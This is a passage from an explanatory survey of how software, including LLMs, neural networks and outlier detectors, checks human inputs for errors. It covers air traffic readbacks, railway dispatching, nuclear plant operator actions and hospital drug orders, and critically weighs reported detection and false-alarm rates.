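Most false alarms came from errors in interpreting the words rather than in recognizing speech, and occurred even when the transcript was perfect. For example, controllers say "on conversion" when they want a pilot to change speed only after switching from one measure of speed to another, perhaps twenty minutes later. The software ignored this phrase until controllers used it in a trial and the team added a rule for it.

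The full system caught 82% of the errors. Helmke and colleagues compare this favourably with the 50 to 63% that approach and tower controllers catch, but the recordings came from controllers of cruising traffic, who caught 90% in the studies the team cites. An assistant that catches fewer errors than controllers do can still help if it catches some that they miss. The 82% doesn't measure how often that happens, because it includes errors that controllers noticed themselves.

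Some of the 87 errors hardly matter, and about half were missing readbacks rather than wrong ones. Helmke and colleagues explain that a pilot who repeats the wrong radio frequency will usually sort the problem out, and that a controller may accept a slightly different speed. But a left turn instead of a right turn needs immediate correction. The team counted every departure from the rules as an error, and acknowledges that someone still has to decide which errors should trigger a warning.

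### Why staged tests give better results

In May 2022, six Icelandic controllers acted out 76 exchanges for the same team, including 51 with deliberate errors. The software again caught 82% of the errors, but this time only 13% of its warnings were false.

The software gave false alarms more often in the trial, where it warned about 6 of the 25 correct readbacks (24%), than in the recordings of real traffic, where it flagged about 7% of the conversations without an error. False alarms still made up a smaller share of the warnings in the trial, because two-thirds of the exchanges contained errors, compared with 4% of the real conversations.

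Tests on computer-generated errors can be even more misleading. The team trained the project's neural network on transcripts in which software had replaced a value in the pilot's reply. On more transcripts of this kind, it caught 98% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 1.6%. On the Icelandic recordings, it caught 43% when used alone, and 78% of its warnings were false. Detection fell partly because the team hadn't designed the network to notice missing readbacks. The false alarms are harder to excuse, although the network did have to cope with imperfect speech recognition, unfamiliar phrases and a much lower base rate of errors.

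### Large language models

LLMs might help work out what a message means, the step that caused most of the trouble in Iceland. Two research groups tested them on readbacks in 2026, but both used text with artificial errors, so their results are closer to the 98% than to the 43%.

Deng and colleagues built their checker around Qwen3-14B, an LLM that can run on a single graphics card. A smaller model first suggests whether the readback is correct, incorrect, incomplete, phrased in a non-standard way, or not a readback at all. The system then finds labelled examples with similar instructions and gives them to the LLM. The LLM writes out the purpose and main values of the instruction and the readback before choosing a category. If it finds an error, the system also produces a corrected readback for the controller.

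The researchers tested this on 1,140 exchanges from Chinese air traffic, which trained controllers had transcribed. The system chose the right category for 91% of all the exchanges and for 91% of the 268 incorrect readbacks. The smaller model alone recognized only 72% of the incorrect ones. With detailed written instructions but neither the examples nor the smaller model, the LLM chose the right category only 43% of the time.

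These figures may understate how many errors the system would flag, because calling an incorrect readback "incomplete" counts as a failure even though the controller would still get a warning. They are much less useful for estimating false alarms in service, because only 48% of the test exchanges were correct readbacks and the researchers had made the faulty ones by altering correct ones. If the system caught 91% of errors and wrongly flagged 9% of correct readbacks, then in 1,000 exchanges, 20 of them containing an error, it would give about 18 useful warnings and 88 false ones.

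*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested several LLMs on 1,000 constructed readbacks. Without further training, the models correctly judged whether a readback was right 71 to 79% of the time. This is a poor result, because 700 of the readbacks contained errors, so a program that called every readback wrong would score 70%. Three smaller models reached 93 to 95% after training on 2,853 additional examples.

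The models had the most persistent difficulty with conditions in instructions. They were better at noticing a wrong number or call sign than a missing condition. "Climb to FL350" and "climb to FL350 after RIVER" both refer to an altitude of about 35,000 feet, but the second allows the climb only after the aircraft passes a point called River. A pilot who leaves out "after RIVER" may climb too early, perhaps into the path of another aircraft.

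The models also rated how serious each error was. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, gave too low a rating in 46% of the examples. The models with extra training still did so in 6 to 8%. An assistant that ranks its warnings by severity could therefore place a dangerous error below a trivial one.

Chang and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy scores hide such failures, because a model can make up for a wrong altitude by getting several unimportant details right. In a separate test of how well models extract instructions, they used a score that prevents this:

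score = exp( Σ wᵢ log(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

For each detail i, mᵢ is 1 if the model recovered it and 0 if it didn't. The weight wᵢ reflects how serious an error in that detail would be, based on ratings from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India. The constant ε is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If a model mistakes flight level 240 for 250, a weighted average is still 0.68 out of 1, whereas this score falls to 0.02. The new score also correlated better with controllers' judgements of the models' output (0.68, compared with 0.44 for a standard measure).

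Given no examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recovered every command with all its required details in 44% of 500 transcripts of real instructions. Some failures only concerned where a phrase began or ended. The researchers didn't have the budget to test all current commercial models, so newer ones may do better. They also warn against treating the results as evidence that any model is ready for use, since the artificial readbacks don't capture how pilots speak.

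*AIRHILT* (2025), which presents a simulator for testing assistants with pilots and controllers, points out that the accuracy and speed a model needs for operational use remain poorly specified.

### A commercial readback checker

Companies have started to sell this technology anyway. In May, the German electronics manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz (2026) announced CERTIUM AI, which it developed with the DLR. The system turns radio conversations into data that a control centre's other software can use, for example to fill in the label beside an aircraft on the radar screen.

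In its flyer, Rohde & Schwarz lists readback error detection as one of several applications and says it adapts each installation to the customer. According to the Finnish trade publication ETN, the system tries to detect mismatches in real time, but the article relies on the company's account and contains no test results. Readback error detection is therefore only the company's claim for now. The Icelandic results come from an earlier research system, so they can't establish how well the product works.

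Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation service, has also tested the technical connections to DLR's speech recognition and interpretation software, a step that comes before measuring how many errors the software catches. *DLR--Skyguide Cooperation Analysis of Data Recordings from August 2025* (Helmke and Ohneiser, 2025) analyses two days of Skyguide's recordings.

### Conflicting clearances on a runway

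A readback check can't detect a wrong instruction that the pilot repeats correctly. For example, if a controller clears one aircraft to land and then clears another to enter the same runway, both pilots may read back their clearances perfectly.

Some airports have a separate tool that checks for conflicting runway clearances. Controllers record each clearance on an electronic flight strip, an on-screen record of the flight, usually with a click as they speak. The software compares the new clearance with the others in force on that runway and warns the controller if the combination is unsafe. It also uses the aircraft's positions, because the same pair of clearances may be safe or dangerous depending on where the aircraft are. For example, an aircraft can routinely enter the runway behind one that has just landed, but it would be dangerous to enter in front of one that is about to land.

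The warning can appear as soon as the controller enters the clearance, often before either aircraft has acted on it. A conventional runway alarm responds only when the aircraft's movements become dangerous, which leaves less time. But the tool relies on what the controller enters, so it checks the wrong information if the controller says one thing and records another, or records it late. Speech recognition could help by comparing the spoken clearance with the electronic strip.

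Both checks would miss some errors. In January 2024, a Japan Coast Guard aircraft entered a runway at Tokyo's Haneda airport, and a landing airliner collided with it. Deng and colleagues explain that the Coast Guard crew mistook information about their place in the departure sequence for permission to enter the runway. The controller hadn't issued conflicting clearances, and the crew had repeated the taxi instruction correctly, so only the aircraft's movement revealed the mistake.

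SMART, a US Federal Aviation Administration tool that dates from September 2026, recommends plans for managing traffic but does not check what controllers enter.

### Take-off data in the cockpit

Pilots also enter numbers that can cause an accident. On 20 March 2009, the crew of Emirates flight 407 from Melbourne to Dubai used a laptop to calculate the engine thrust and speeds for take-off. The aircraft was an Airbus A340-500 with 275 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the crew had entered a weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9, so the laptop returned settings for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter.

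The aircraft accelerated too slowly, and its tail struck the runway when the crew tried to lift off. The captain selected full thrust, but the aircraft ran past the end of the runway and hit airport equipment before it climbed away. It returned to Melbourne and landed safely, and nobody was hurt.

Fixed limits would not have caught this one-digit slip, because an A340-500 can properly take off at 263 tonnes on a shorter flight. The investigators noted that the pilots were used to large variations in weight and take-off speed, which made it harder to notice that the results were wrong. Comparing the mistaken weight with the one in the aircraft's flight management computer, which was close to the true weight, would have worked better. The crew's procedures included checks that should have exposed the difference, but the crew carried them out imperfectly and missed it.

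Newer aircraft can make some of these comparisons automatically. Airbus, for example, offers software that checks whether the take-off speeds are consistent with each other and with the entered weight, and whether the runway is long enough. Some of its aircraft also monitor acceleration during take-off and warn the crew if it is lower than expected.

The checks on entered data still depend on someone supplying the correct weight, since airliners don't normally measure their own weight. If an error in the loading documents gives both computers the same wrong weight, all the numbers will agree. Monitoring acceleration during takeoff could reveal such an error. With the same thrust, and ignoring drag and friction, an aircraft of 362.9 tonnes accelerates about 28% more slowly than one of 262.9 tonnes. But the effect of a smaller error may be hard to distinguish from that of wind or a sloping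 runway. The warning also comes when the aircraft is already moving, so the crew has only seconds to decide whether to stop.

### Why railways have less for an assistant to catch

Railways rely much more on interlocks. Before a signal can turn green, the interlocking checks that the track ahead is clear, that the points (movable rails that direct a train from one track to another) are in the right position, and that no other train has a conflicting route. It then locks the points until the train has passed. If a dispatcher tries to send two trains towards each other on a single track, the system blocks the command. Many wrong inputs therefore cause a delay at worst.

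This protection has a gap when equipment fails. A faulty sensor can make an empty section of track appear occupied, so the interlocking holds every train at a red signal. To keep traffic moving, dispatchers can authorize a driver to pass the signal. They must first confirm by other means that the track is clear, because the interlocking will not stop the train if they are wrong.

A dispatcher made such an error near Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, on 9 February 2016. Two commuter trains were due to pass each other at a station on a single-track line. The dispatcher used a substitute signal, a pattern of white lights that lets a driver pass a red signal, to send one train onto the single track while the other was already approaching from the opposite direction. He noticed the error and made an emergency radio call, but it didn't reach the drivers in time. Twelve people died in the collision, and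 a court found that the dispatcher had been playing a game on his phone.

The interlocking had correctly blocked a normal signal for the train, and the dispatcher bypassed it with a procedure meant for faults. When a dispatcher selects a substitute signal, a checking assistant could look for another train with permission to enter the same section and, if it finds one, require a second person to confirm the command.

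Such an assistant would need information that doesn't depend on the failed equipment. If it used the same faulty sensor as the interlocking, it would warn dispatchers every time they had a good reason to use the substitute signal, and they would learn to ignore its warnings. Satellite positions from the trains might provide an independent check if they are accurate enough to tell neighbouring tracks apart.

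### Anomaly detection and autonomous route setting

Researchers at the DLR and the Spanish technology company Indra have also drawn on anomaly detection for dispatching, but they want to automate more of the work. Today's automatic route setting follows fixed rules. If a train's position matches the timetable, the software requests the planned route; otherwise it prompts the dispatcher for a decision. *Increase Safety in Regional Networks with Decentralization* (Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano, 2024) proposes a system in which each set of points would make its own decisions and negotiate with others nearby. The system would sit between the traffic management system and the interlocking and use their existing connections.

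Lamm and colleagues use computer security as their example of an autonomous system. Security software uses outlier detection to flag suspicious network activity, such as a burst of failed logins, and may also block the source without waiting for an administrator. The researchers see a parallel with railways because both railways and computer networks direct traffic through a series of junctions.

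The 2024 paper uses this as an analogy and doesn't describe a detector that learns from dispatchers' past commands. Its proposed system would choose routes itself instead of warning a dispatcher about a route that looks wrong. A checking assistant for dispatchers could apply the idea more directly by learning which commands are normal for a given timetable and set of train positions. Like any outlier detector, though, it would have trouble with rare commands that are correct.

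The published work is at an early stage. Lamm and colleagues describe how the system would handle two situations based on accident reports: trains meeting on a single-track line and trains converging at a junction. They planned to connect it to a realistic simulation in Indra's laboratory and left the prototype to future work. The full concept study, *Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies* (Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano, submitted February 2025), draws on three accident reports and still lists the laboratory set-up as planned.

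## What do they catch in power plants and other facilities?

An assistant can catch more in nuclear control rooms than on railways. Some protective systems start automatically, but in an emergency operators carry out most actions by hand, following written procedures. Software can check their actions against these procedures, and simulators can supply the accident records that real plants lack. Researchers have therefore worked out designs for nuclear plants in some detail, although they have mostly tested them on simulated data.

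### A filter with two stages

Researchers at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) in South Korea have worked since at least 2018 on an assistant that checks nuclear operators' actions. In *An Unsafe Acts Autodetection Process in Nuclear Power Plant Operations*, Ahn and Lee (2018) call it the Concealed Intelligent Agent because it stays hidden until it gives a warning.

The assistant checks whether the operator's action follows the procedure. If it doesn't, the assistant predicts whether the departure will threaten a critical safety function, such as cooling the reactor core or containing radioactive material. It warns the operator only if it predicts such a threat, and it gives its reasons and a possible remedy. The operator then decides what to do.

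The second check is necessary because operators sometimes depart from a procedure on purpose. Ahn and Lee explain that experienced operators may change the order of steps or add one of their own, and that this can make the plant safer. Operators would soon lose confidence in an assistant that warned them every time they did this.

Suppose that operators depart from the procedure 1,000 times, and that 100 of these departures are harmful. With the first check alone, only one warning in ten would concern a harmful departure. If the second check flagged 90% of the harmful departures and 5% of the harmless ones, the assistant would give 135 warnings, 90 of them about harmful departures. But it would give no warning about the other ten harmful departures, which the first check had found.

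### Checking the procedure

The software must identify the operator's current step before it can compare an action with the procedure. The UNIST group represents the procedure as a coloured Petri net, a diagram in which tokens carrying data move from one point to the next when the plant and the operator satisfy the conditions for a step. The software updates the diagram with readings from the plant and commands from the operator.

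Many steps are easy to check. Starting an air compressor, for example, takes one command, which either appears in the data or doesn't. Another step may be to check whether the water level in a steam generator is at least 6%, which a simple rule can determine.

A procedure step is harder to check if it depends on whether the pressure or temperature is rising, steady or falling. A graph in Ahn and Lee (2019), *Complex Decision Using Deep Learning Algorithm in Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, shows a coolant temperature that drifts downward over the whole record but holds at about 250°C for the last ten seconds. Whether it should be called falling or steady depends on how far back the operator looks, and the procedure may require opposite actions in the two cases.

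Ahn and Lee trained a neural network to predict whether people would judge a quantity to be rising, steady or falling. They showed simulated records to students playing the part of operators, and trained the network on the percentage who chose each answer. In 24 of the 25 examples that the paper lists, the network's top answer matches the students' most common answer.

This result measures agreement with students, who often disagreed among themselves. In one example, 38% chose falling, 33% rising and 29% steady. An operator who disagrees with the most common answer in such a case hasn't clearly made an error, which is another reason not to warn based on the first check alone.

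The group later tested the procedure check on data from a simplified nuclear simulator. Ahn and Lee (2020) conclude cautiously in *Deep learning-based procedure compliance check system for nuclear power plant emergency operation* that it showed the potential to detect departures from the procedure. The software can't check some steps. If the procedure sends somebody to inspect a pump, for example, the software can't judge what they found.

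### Comparing two possible futures

For the second check, Bae and Lee (2019), in *Framework for Operator Manipulation Validation System using Plant Parameter Prediction*, propose forecasting the plant's future twice. One forecast starts from the plant's current state, including whatever the operator has just done. The other starts from the state the plant would be in if the operator had followed the procedure. The software constructs this second state differently for each kind of departure:

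| What the procedure requires | What the operator does | What the second forecast assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An action | Operates different equipment | The operator took the required action instead |
| An action | Nothing | The operator took the required action |
| No action | Operates some equipment | The operator left it alone |

The software then assesses both forecasts with the decision trees that operators use to judge the state of each safety function. If the operator's version is worse, the software reports an error in a pop-up window that shows both forecasts. The second row of the table covers lapses, which a check on entered values can't detect.

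Both forecasts assume that the operator will take no further action, which Bae and Lee acknowledge can misrepresent the operator's intentions. The method also covers only the operation of equipment, not the diagnosis behind it. A crew that chose the wrong procedure and followed it perfectly would probably pass the first check, so the software would never run the second.

*Operation validation system to prevent human errors in nuclear power plants* (Ahn, Bae and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that uses neural networks in both stages. The system still warns operators only when it predicts that an error will harm the plant.

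### Separating the accident from the action

The second check depends on accurate forecasts. Conventional simulations of heat and flow are accurate but too slow to run during an emergency, so the UNIST group trained neural networks to imitate a simulator. *Real-time prediction of nuclear power plant parameter trends following operator actions* (2021) describes the group's earlier model, which was usually accurate but made a few forecasts that were badly wrong.

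*Two-stage prediction model of nuclear power plant parameter trends* (Jung, Bae and Lee, 2024) examines one of these failures. For a large coolant leak in which the operator did nothing, the model wrongly predicted that a coolant temperature would drop sharply and then recover. In the training data, the only similar leak with a sharp drop was one in which an operator had also stopped a coolant pump. The model had apparently learned to predict the drop from the size of the leak. Its error exceeded 30%, enough for an assistant to warn of an operator mistake because of a temperature drop that wasn't going to happen.

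The new model separates the effects of the accident and the action:

1. The Accident Trend Predictor takes two sets of readings from before the action, 30 seconds apart. It forecasts 25 quantities, such as temperatures and pressures, for the next ten minutes as if the operator hadn't acted.
2. The Operator Action Impact Evaluator takes this forecast and the readings from just before and just after the action. It produces a second forecast that includes the action's effect.
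3. The operator sees both forecasts on one graph, and the gap between them is the estimated effect of the action.

The researchers train the first network, then freeze it while they train the second, so the second has to learn only the difference the action makes.

In one test, coolant is leaking through a 35-square-centimetre hole when the operator wrongly opens a relief valve. The coolant temperature is forecast to fall whether the valve is open or closed, but it falls faster with the valve open. An operator who saw only one of these forecasts couldn't tell how much of the fall was due to the valve.

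### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jung and colleagues trained the model on 1,153 simulated scenarios and tested it on 35 others. Every scenario involved a coolant leak, broken tubes in a steam generator, or an unnecessary reactor shutdown. The researchers inserted plausible operator errors into the simulations, taking them from an analysis of emergency procedures rather than from real operators.

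The 35 tests produced 875 curves. In the first version of the model, 93.6% of the predicted curves stayed within a 5% error band for the full ten minutes, compared with 91.7% for the 2021 model. The first version's other 56 curves left the band at some point, an average of 1.6 per scenario. Only six went outside a 10% band at three or more points.

This advantage almost disappeared in the version the same researchers presented in October. *Deep Learning Model for Predicting Future Trends of NPP Parameters* (Jung, Bae and Lee, 2024) reports a typical error (root mean square) of 1.93% of each quantity's range, compared with 1.95% for the 2021 model. The main benefit of the new design may therefore be that it shows operators the effect of their action separately. However, the forecast without the action was less accurate, with a typical error of 2.9%, and the gap between the curves contains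 the errors of both forecasts, so a small gap may mean very little.

None of these figures measures how often an assistant would catch an error or give a false alarm. A 4% forecast error might not matter when the temperature is far from a safety limit, but near the limit it could cause a false alarm or make the assistant miss a problem.

Jung and colleagues chose neural networks for their speed but report no running time. In their tests, the model needed readings from after the action, so a warning would come only once the valve was open. They propose a screen that would show the two forecasts before the operator confirms an action. The software would then have to estimate the readings the action will produce instead of measuring them. The researchers haven't reported testing this screen with operators.

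A ten-minute forecast will also miss errors with delayed effects. For example, switching off a standby pump may not change any of the 25 quantities until the plant needs that pump. Jung, Bae and Lee presented work on longer forecasts in July 2026.

### The right action at the wrong time

An operator may also choose the right action but take it too late. *AI-Based Framework for Assessing Operator Mitigation Actions During Abnormal Conditions* (Park, Jeon and Na, 2025) uses a neural network to estimate how long the operator has to act. This estimate could give an assistant the deadline it needs to detect lapses.

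The researchers, from Chosun University in South Korea, simulated a spray valve that sticks open and lowers the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. They varied how far the valve opened and when the operator closed it, which gave them 120 cases. In their examples, closing it after 5 seconds kept the pressure above the level that triggers an alert, but closing it after 20 seconds might not. The water level stayed fairly stable in both cases, so the deadline for closing the valve depends on which safety function the software checks.

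An operator could hardly notice the fault, read a warning and close the valve within a few seconds, so an automatic response may be more suitable. The study tested the method on only 12 cases, and it presents predicted curves for this one fault instead of a detection rate. Park and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has verified the method in a real plant.

### Reviewing operators' logs

Chinese researchers have taken a less intrusive approach. *Human Performance Detection Using Operator Action Log of Nuclear Power Plant* compares logged commands with a written procedure, mainly to review operators' work afterwards. It says that some plants have ignored or concealed events involving human error, partly to avoid interrupting operation and partly to protect operators from blame. Investigations then tend to blame the control-room interface or the procedure, whereas the usual complaint is that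 investigators are too quick to blame the operator.

Logs have also grown so large that reviewing them by hand takes a long time, and some Chinese plants have begun to consider software that would help. But the researchers demonstrate this method only on the example mentioned earlier, a log of 15 commands over 39 minutes, which isn't enough to establish how accurate the method is. They don't say whether the log came from a real plant or how long the method takes to run.

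Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) extend the idea in their Operating Procedures Supervision System. It measures how far operators depart from the procedure and separately assesses three safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, containing radioactive material and removing leftover heat. A risk matrix then combines the departure with its effect on the plant. The system is meant to supervise operators during operation and review their actions afterwards, but Dai and colleagues demonstrate only the review, using an example.

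The UNIST filter and the log review respond to the same actions in different ways:

| Operator's action | Effect on the plant | UNIST filter | Log review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the procedure | Acceptable | No warning | No report |
| Departs from the procedure | Acceptable | No warning | Reports the departure |
| Follows the procedure | Harmful | No warning | No report |
| Departs from the procedure | Harmful | Warns the operator | Reports the departure |

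They differ in the second row because a warning about a harmless departure would distract an operator in an emergency, whereas a quality assurance team can examine the departure the following week. The team may want to know about it because a shortcut that does no visible harm can still put extra stress on equipment or reveal a badly written procedure.

Neither method detects the case in the third row, where the operator follows a procedure that doesn't suit the situation. The supervision system by Dai and colleagues might reveal it, because it assesses the safety functions whether or not the operator is following the procedure.

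### An experiment at a simulated chemical plant

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested AI support with people operating a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The AI recommended what to do when something went wrong, so it was an adviser rather than a pure input checker. The experiment still provides some evidence about how people in a control room treat guidance from software.

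The 92 participants had an average age of 25 and were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. They had an hour of training and then an hour to deal with three equipment failures of increasing difficulty. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 and gave each successive group one more form of support:

- Group 1 had paper procedures and alarms in no order of importance.
- Group 2 had paper procedures, but the display ranked the alarms by importance.
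- Group 3 had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures.
- Group 4 had ranked alarms, on-screen procedures and the AI.

The analysis included 87 of the participants. Ranking the alarms helped most in the hardest scenario, in which a cooling fault set off many alarms at once and threatened to overheat the reactor. Group 2 failed to control the temperature significantly less often than Group 1 (p = 0.034). The failure rates of these two groups did not differ significantly in the two easier scenarios.

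On-screen procedures had a less consistent effect. Group 3 responded significantly faster than Group 2 in the easiest scenario (p = 0.029) but not in the second. This single result is weak evidence, because the researchers made about 30 comparisons between Groups 1 and 2 alone, and one or two of those would normally appear significant by chance.

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports, from the researchers' notes on the sessions, that several participants didn't immediately notice the AI's suggestions. Some skipped crucial steps while using it and failed to solve the problem. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had too little time to work through a procedure.

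Participants who tried to follow both the AI and the procedure sometimes thought the two conflicted. This made their performance worse, and they stopped using the AI. These observations can't establish whether the AI reduced errors, workload or response time overall, and experienced operators might use it differently. But the observations suggest that a checking assistant should show which step of the procedure its warning refers to, so that operators don't have to reconcile two sets of instructions.

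In the same experiment, one participant tried to close a window on the screen and pressed the emergency shutdown button instead. Both buttons were blue. The researchers had already changed the colour of the shutdown button after an earlier participant pressed it by accident. A confirmation prompt might have prevented the second slip, but moving the buttons apart would probably be better, because an operator who needs an emergency shutdown shouldn't have to wait.

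Amazu and colleagues also searched the simulator's logs for signs that a participant was likely to fail, such as the number of displays opened and alarms acknowledged. Software based on these signs could offer help before the operator entered anything wrong, but it couldn't identify which input was mistaken.

### Finding the right valve

A worker outside the control room may turn the wrong one of several similar valves. The control-room software may be unable to detect the mistake until the flow changes.

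*Using Computer Vision to Reduce Human Errors* describes a system that helps workers as they walk through a nuclear plant. One program works out from sensor data which valves need attention. A second program, the object detector YOLO version 3, finds those valves in a camera image and highlights them in real time. The developers built a simulation of tanks and valves, with random noise in the readings, to develop the sensor analysis and to test how operators react to faults such as an overflowing tank.

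The system highlights the right valve instead of warning about the wrong one, so it is partly an adviser. To check the worker's action, it would have to recognize which valve they were reaching for and compare it with the right one. Identical valves would make this difficult unless the camera could read their labels or the software knew the worker's exact position.

### What facilities use today

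Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a South Korean utility that also funded some of UNIST's early work, piloted a related system called TOSS at its working Shin Wolsong nuclear plant, according to Park (2023), in *KHNP develops world's first accident monitoring system for nuclear reactors*. TOSS monitors the plant and alerts operators when the plant enters a condition that restricts how they may run it. It also gives them checks to make and actions to take. Because TOSS responds to the state of the plant, its alerts are closer to process alarms than to warnings about an operator's input.

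Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, uses AI outside reactor control. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) describes systems that search millions of documents to help with licensing and should later help schedule maintenance. Errors in this work matter, but staff usually have time to find them before they affect the reactor.

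Grid operators have used a conventional form of consequence checking for much longer. Before switching a line out of service, they can simulate the change to see whether it would overload another line. The simulation programs calculate the flow of electricity from physical laws rather than learning it from examples. But they help only if the operator runs them, whereas a checking assistant would examine every switching command automatically.

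At water plants, a fixed limit would be enough to catch an entry as extreme as the one at Oldsmar. Learned models are more useful for chemical plants and reactors, where a valve position may be safe or dangerous depending on many other readings.

The UNIST group is now designing software for commercial plants. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a display that fits into a plant's control system. It lists possible diagnoses with the evidence for each and shows how much time remains before the reactor shuts down automatically. It advises operators before they choose a procedure, so it could help with misdiagnoses that the two-stage filter would probably miss.

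Cho and Lee also explain why AI has been slow to reach nuclear control rooms. Models can behave unpredictably in situations that their training data didn't cover, faulty instruments can give them wrong readings, and a real plant doesn't behave exactly like the simulator that produced the data. The UNIST forecasting model is exposed to all these problems, since its training data and its tests came from the same simplified simulator. Running it in shadow mode at a working plant would help measure the difference between simulated and real readings. But serious accidents are so rare that even years of operation might not show whether the model can catch the errors that matter most.

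## What do they catch in drug orders, infusion pumps and radiotherapy?

Hospitals have plenty of real inputs for testing a checking assistant, because they keep records of millions of drug orders and their pharmacists already find and correct some of the wrong ones. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), which introduces a test of LLMs on prescription review, cites estimates that preventable medication errors cause 7,000 to 9,000 deaths a year in the United States.

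An error can occur when a doctor orders a drug, when someone draws it into a syringe, or when a nurse sets the pump that delivers it. Each step needs its own check, because a nurse can program the pump wrongly even when the order is correct.

### Rules and outliers in drug orders

Most hospital ordering software checks each order against written rules, such as maximum doses, known allergies and pairs of drugs that interact dangerously. An order can pass all these checks and still be wrong. For example, a doctor choosing from an alphabetical list might pick hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, instead of hydroxyzine, which relieves itching. The dose may be normal for hydralazine, and the patient may take nothing that interacts with it.

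Outlier detection can catch this error because it considers who usually receives each drug. MedAware, a commercial system from Israel, uses past medical records to model which patients are likely to receive each drug, and in what circumstances. A patient with normal blood pressure and no heart disease would look out of place among those who take hydralazine. But the same patient would look equally out of place if they had high blood pressure that nobody had recorded.

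### The MedAware studies

Schiff, Volk and Volodarskaya (2017), in *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, ran MedAware on the past records of 747,985 outpatients. It produced 15,693 warnings. The researchers checked 300 of them against the patients' charts and found that about three-quarters of those were valid.

*Machine learning for medication error detection*, a review by Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026), reports that 56% of the valid warnings had high clinical value, 19% medium and 25% low. So about 57% of all the warnings the researchers checked were both valid and of at least medium value. No clinician saw the warnings at the time, so the study couldn't measure whether anyone would have acted on them.

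Segal, Segev and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events*, tested that on a working hospital ward in Israel over 16 months. MedAware ran alongside the hospital's older rule-based system and checked 78,017 prescriptions. It gave 282 warnings, about one for every 277 prescriptions. The ward's staff judged 85% of the warnings clinically valid and 80% useful.

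The number of orders that changed is less certain. Nagata and colleagues report that doctors stopped or changed 135 prescriptions, which would be 48% of the warnings, but the study's own abstract gives 43%. Either figure is high for this kind of software. However, the study had no comparison group, and doctors might have changed some of the orders without the warnings.

Also, 60% of the warnings came after the hospital had dispensed the drug, because the patient's condition had changed. For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure may become dangerous if the patient's blood pressure falls. These warnings can be valuable, but they concern orders that became wrong after the doctor entered them. That leaves about 113 warnings on new orders, or seven a month.

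In a third study, *Using a machine learning system to identify and prevent medication prescribing errors*, Rozenblum, Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues (2020) used outpatient records from two academic medical centres in Boston. They found that the centres' existing software would not have generated 68.2% of MedAware's warnings. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of the warnings clinically valid. This is fairly good evidence that outlier detection finds problems that rules miss.

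### The errors that drew no warning

All three studies measured how many of MedAware's warnings were right. None of them counted the wrong orders that MedAware accepted, so their results could have been the same whether it caught one error in ten or nine in ten.

By a rough calculation, MedAware may have missed many of the ward's prescription errors. Nagata and colleagues cite a systematic review that found errors in at least 2% of prescriptions. At that rate, the ward's 78,017 prescriptions would have contained about 1,560 errors. Even if each of the 240 or so valid warnings concerned a different error, MedAware would have found only about 15% of the total. The true share could be higher, since the ward may have had fewer errors and the older system may have stopped some of them first. Many of the missed errors would have been minor.

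The same problem affects comparisons with rule-based software. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a set of case studies from 2026, reports that MedAware gave nearly 100 times fewer warnings than the older system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, and that its warnings were five times more clinically relevant. If this means that each MedAware warning was five times as likely to be relevant, the older system gave about 20 times as many relevant warnings, though staff had to find them among far more irrelevant ones. The case study also reports that MedAware led to over eight times as many prescribing changes, but doesn't specify whether this is per warning or in total.

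### Twenty-two studies of machine learning

The review by Hêche and colleagues, posted as a preprint in February 2026, covers studies published between 2015 and April 2025. They found 581 different articles and kept 22. They excluded software that relied only on rules or on simple statistical methods such as logistic regression.

Fifteen of the 22 studies dealt with prescriptions and four with giving drugs to patients. More than half used only past records, and five took place in simulated settings. Four were prospective, meaning that researchers collected new data as events happened, but three of these did so mainly to build a model. The fourth was the MedAware study on the Israeli ward. In another study, of orthopaedic patients in China, researchers trained a model on past records and then tested it prospectively. Hêche and colleagues credit this deployment with lower costs and shorter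 hospital stays.

The models that learned from labelled examples typically scored between 0.71 and 0.92 on a measure called AUROC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen wrong order a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful warnings, as three of the studies show:

| What the model looked for | AUROC | Share of problem orders caught | Share of warnings that were right |
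| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doses of the steroid prednisolone that needed correcting (Japan) | 0.92 | 95% | 1.3% |
| Unsuitable prescriptions around orthopaedic surgery (China) | 0.92 | 80% | About 64% |
| Orders in which pharmacists intervened (France) | 0.83 | 46% | About 80% |

The review doesn't give the last figure for the Chinese and French models, but it can be worked out from their other scores. The Japanese model would have given about 76 false alarms for every useful warning, despite having the same AUROC as the Chinese one. The French model missed more than half of the problem orders, but pharmacists could generally trust its warnings. These differences come partly from how common errors were and partly from where the researchers set the threshold.

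Hêche and colleagues found that often more than 75% of an outlier detector's warnings were right, but that researchers hadn't systematically measured how many errors the detectors missed. One exception is a Brazilian detector that used only the dose and how often the patient took it. It caught 90% of abnormal prescriptions, and 61% of its warnings were right.

Twelve of the studies each took place at a single hospital or clinic, so it is unclear how well the models would work at others. Only one study used an LLM, and it tested the models on just 18 invented cases. Only one of the datasets was public, which leaves researchers little shared data for comparing their systems.

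### A test that counted the misses

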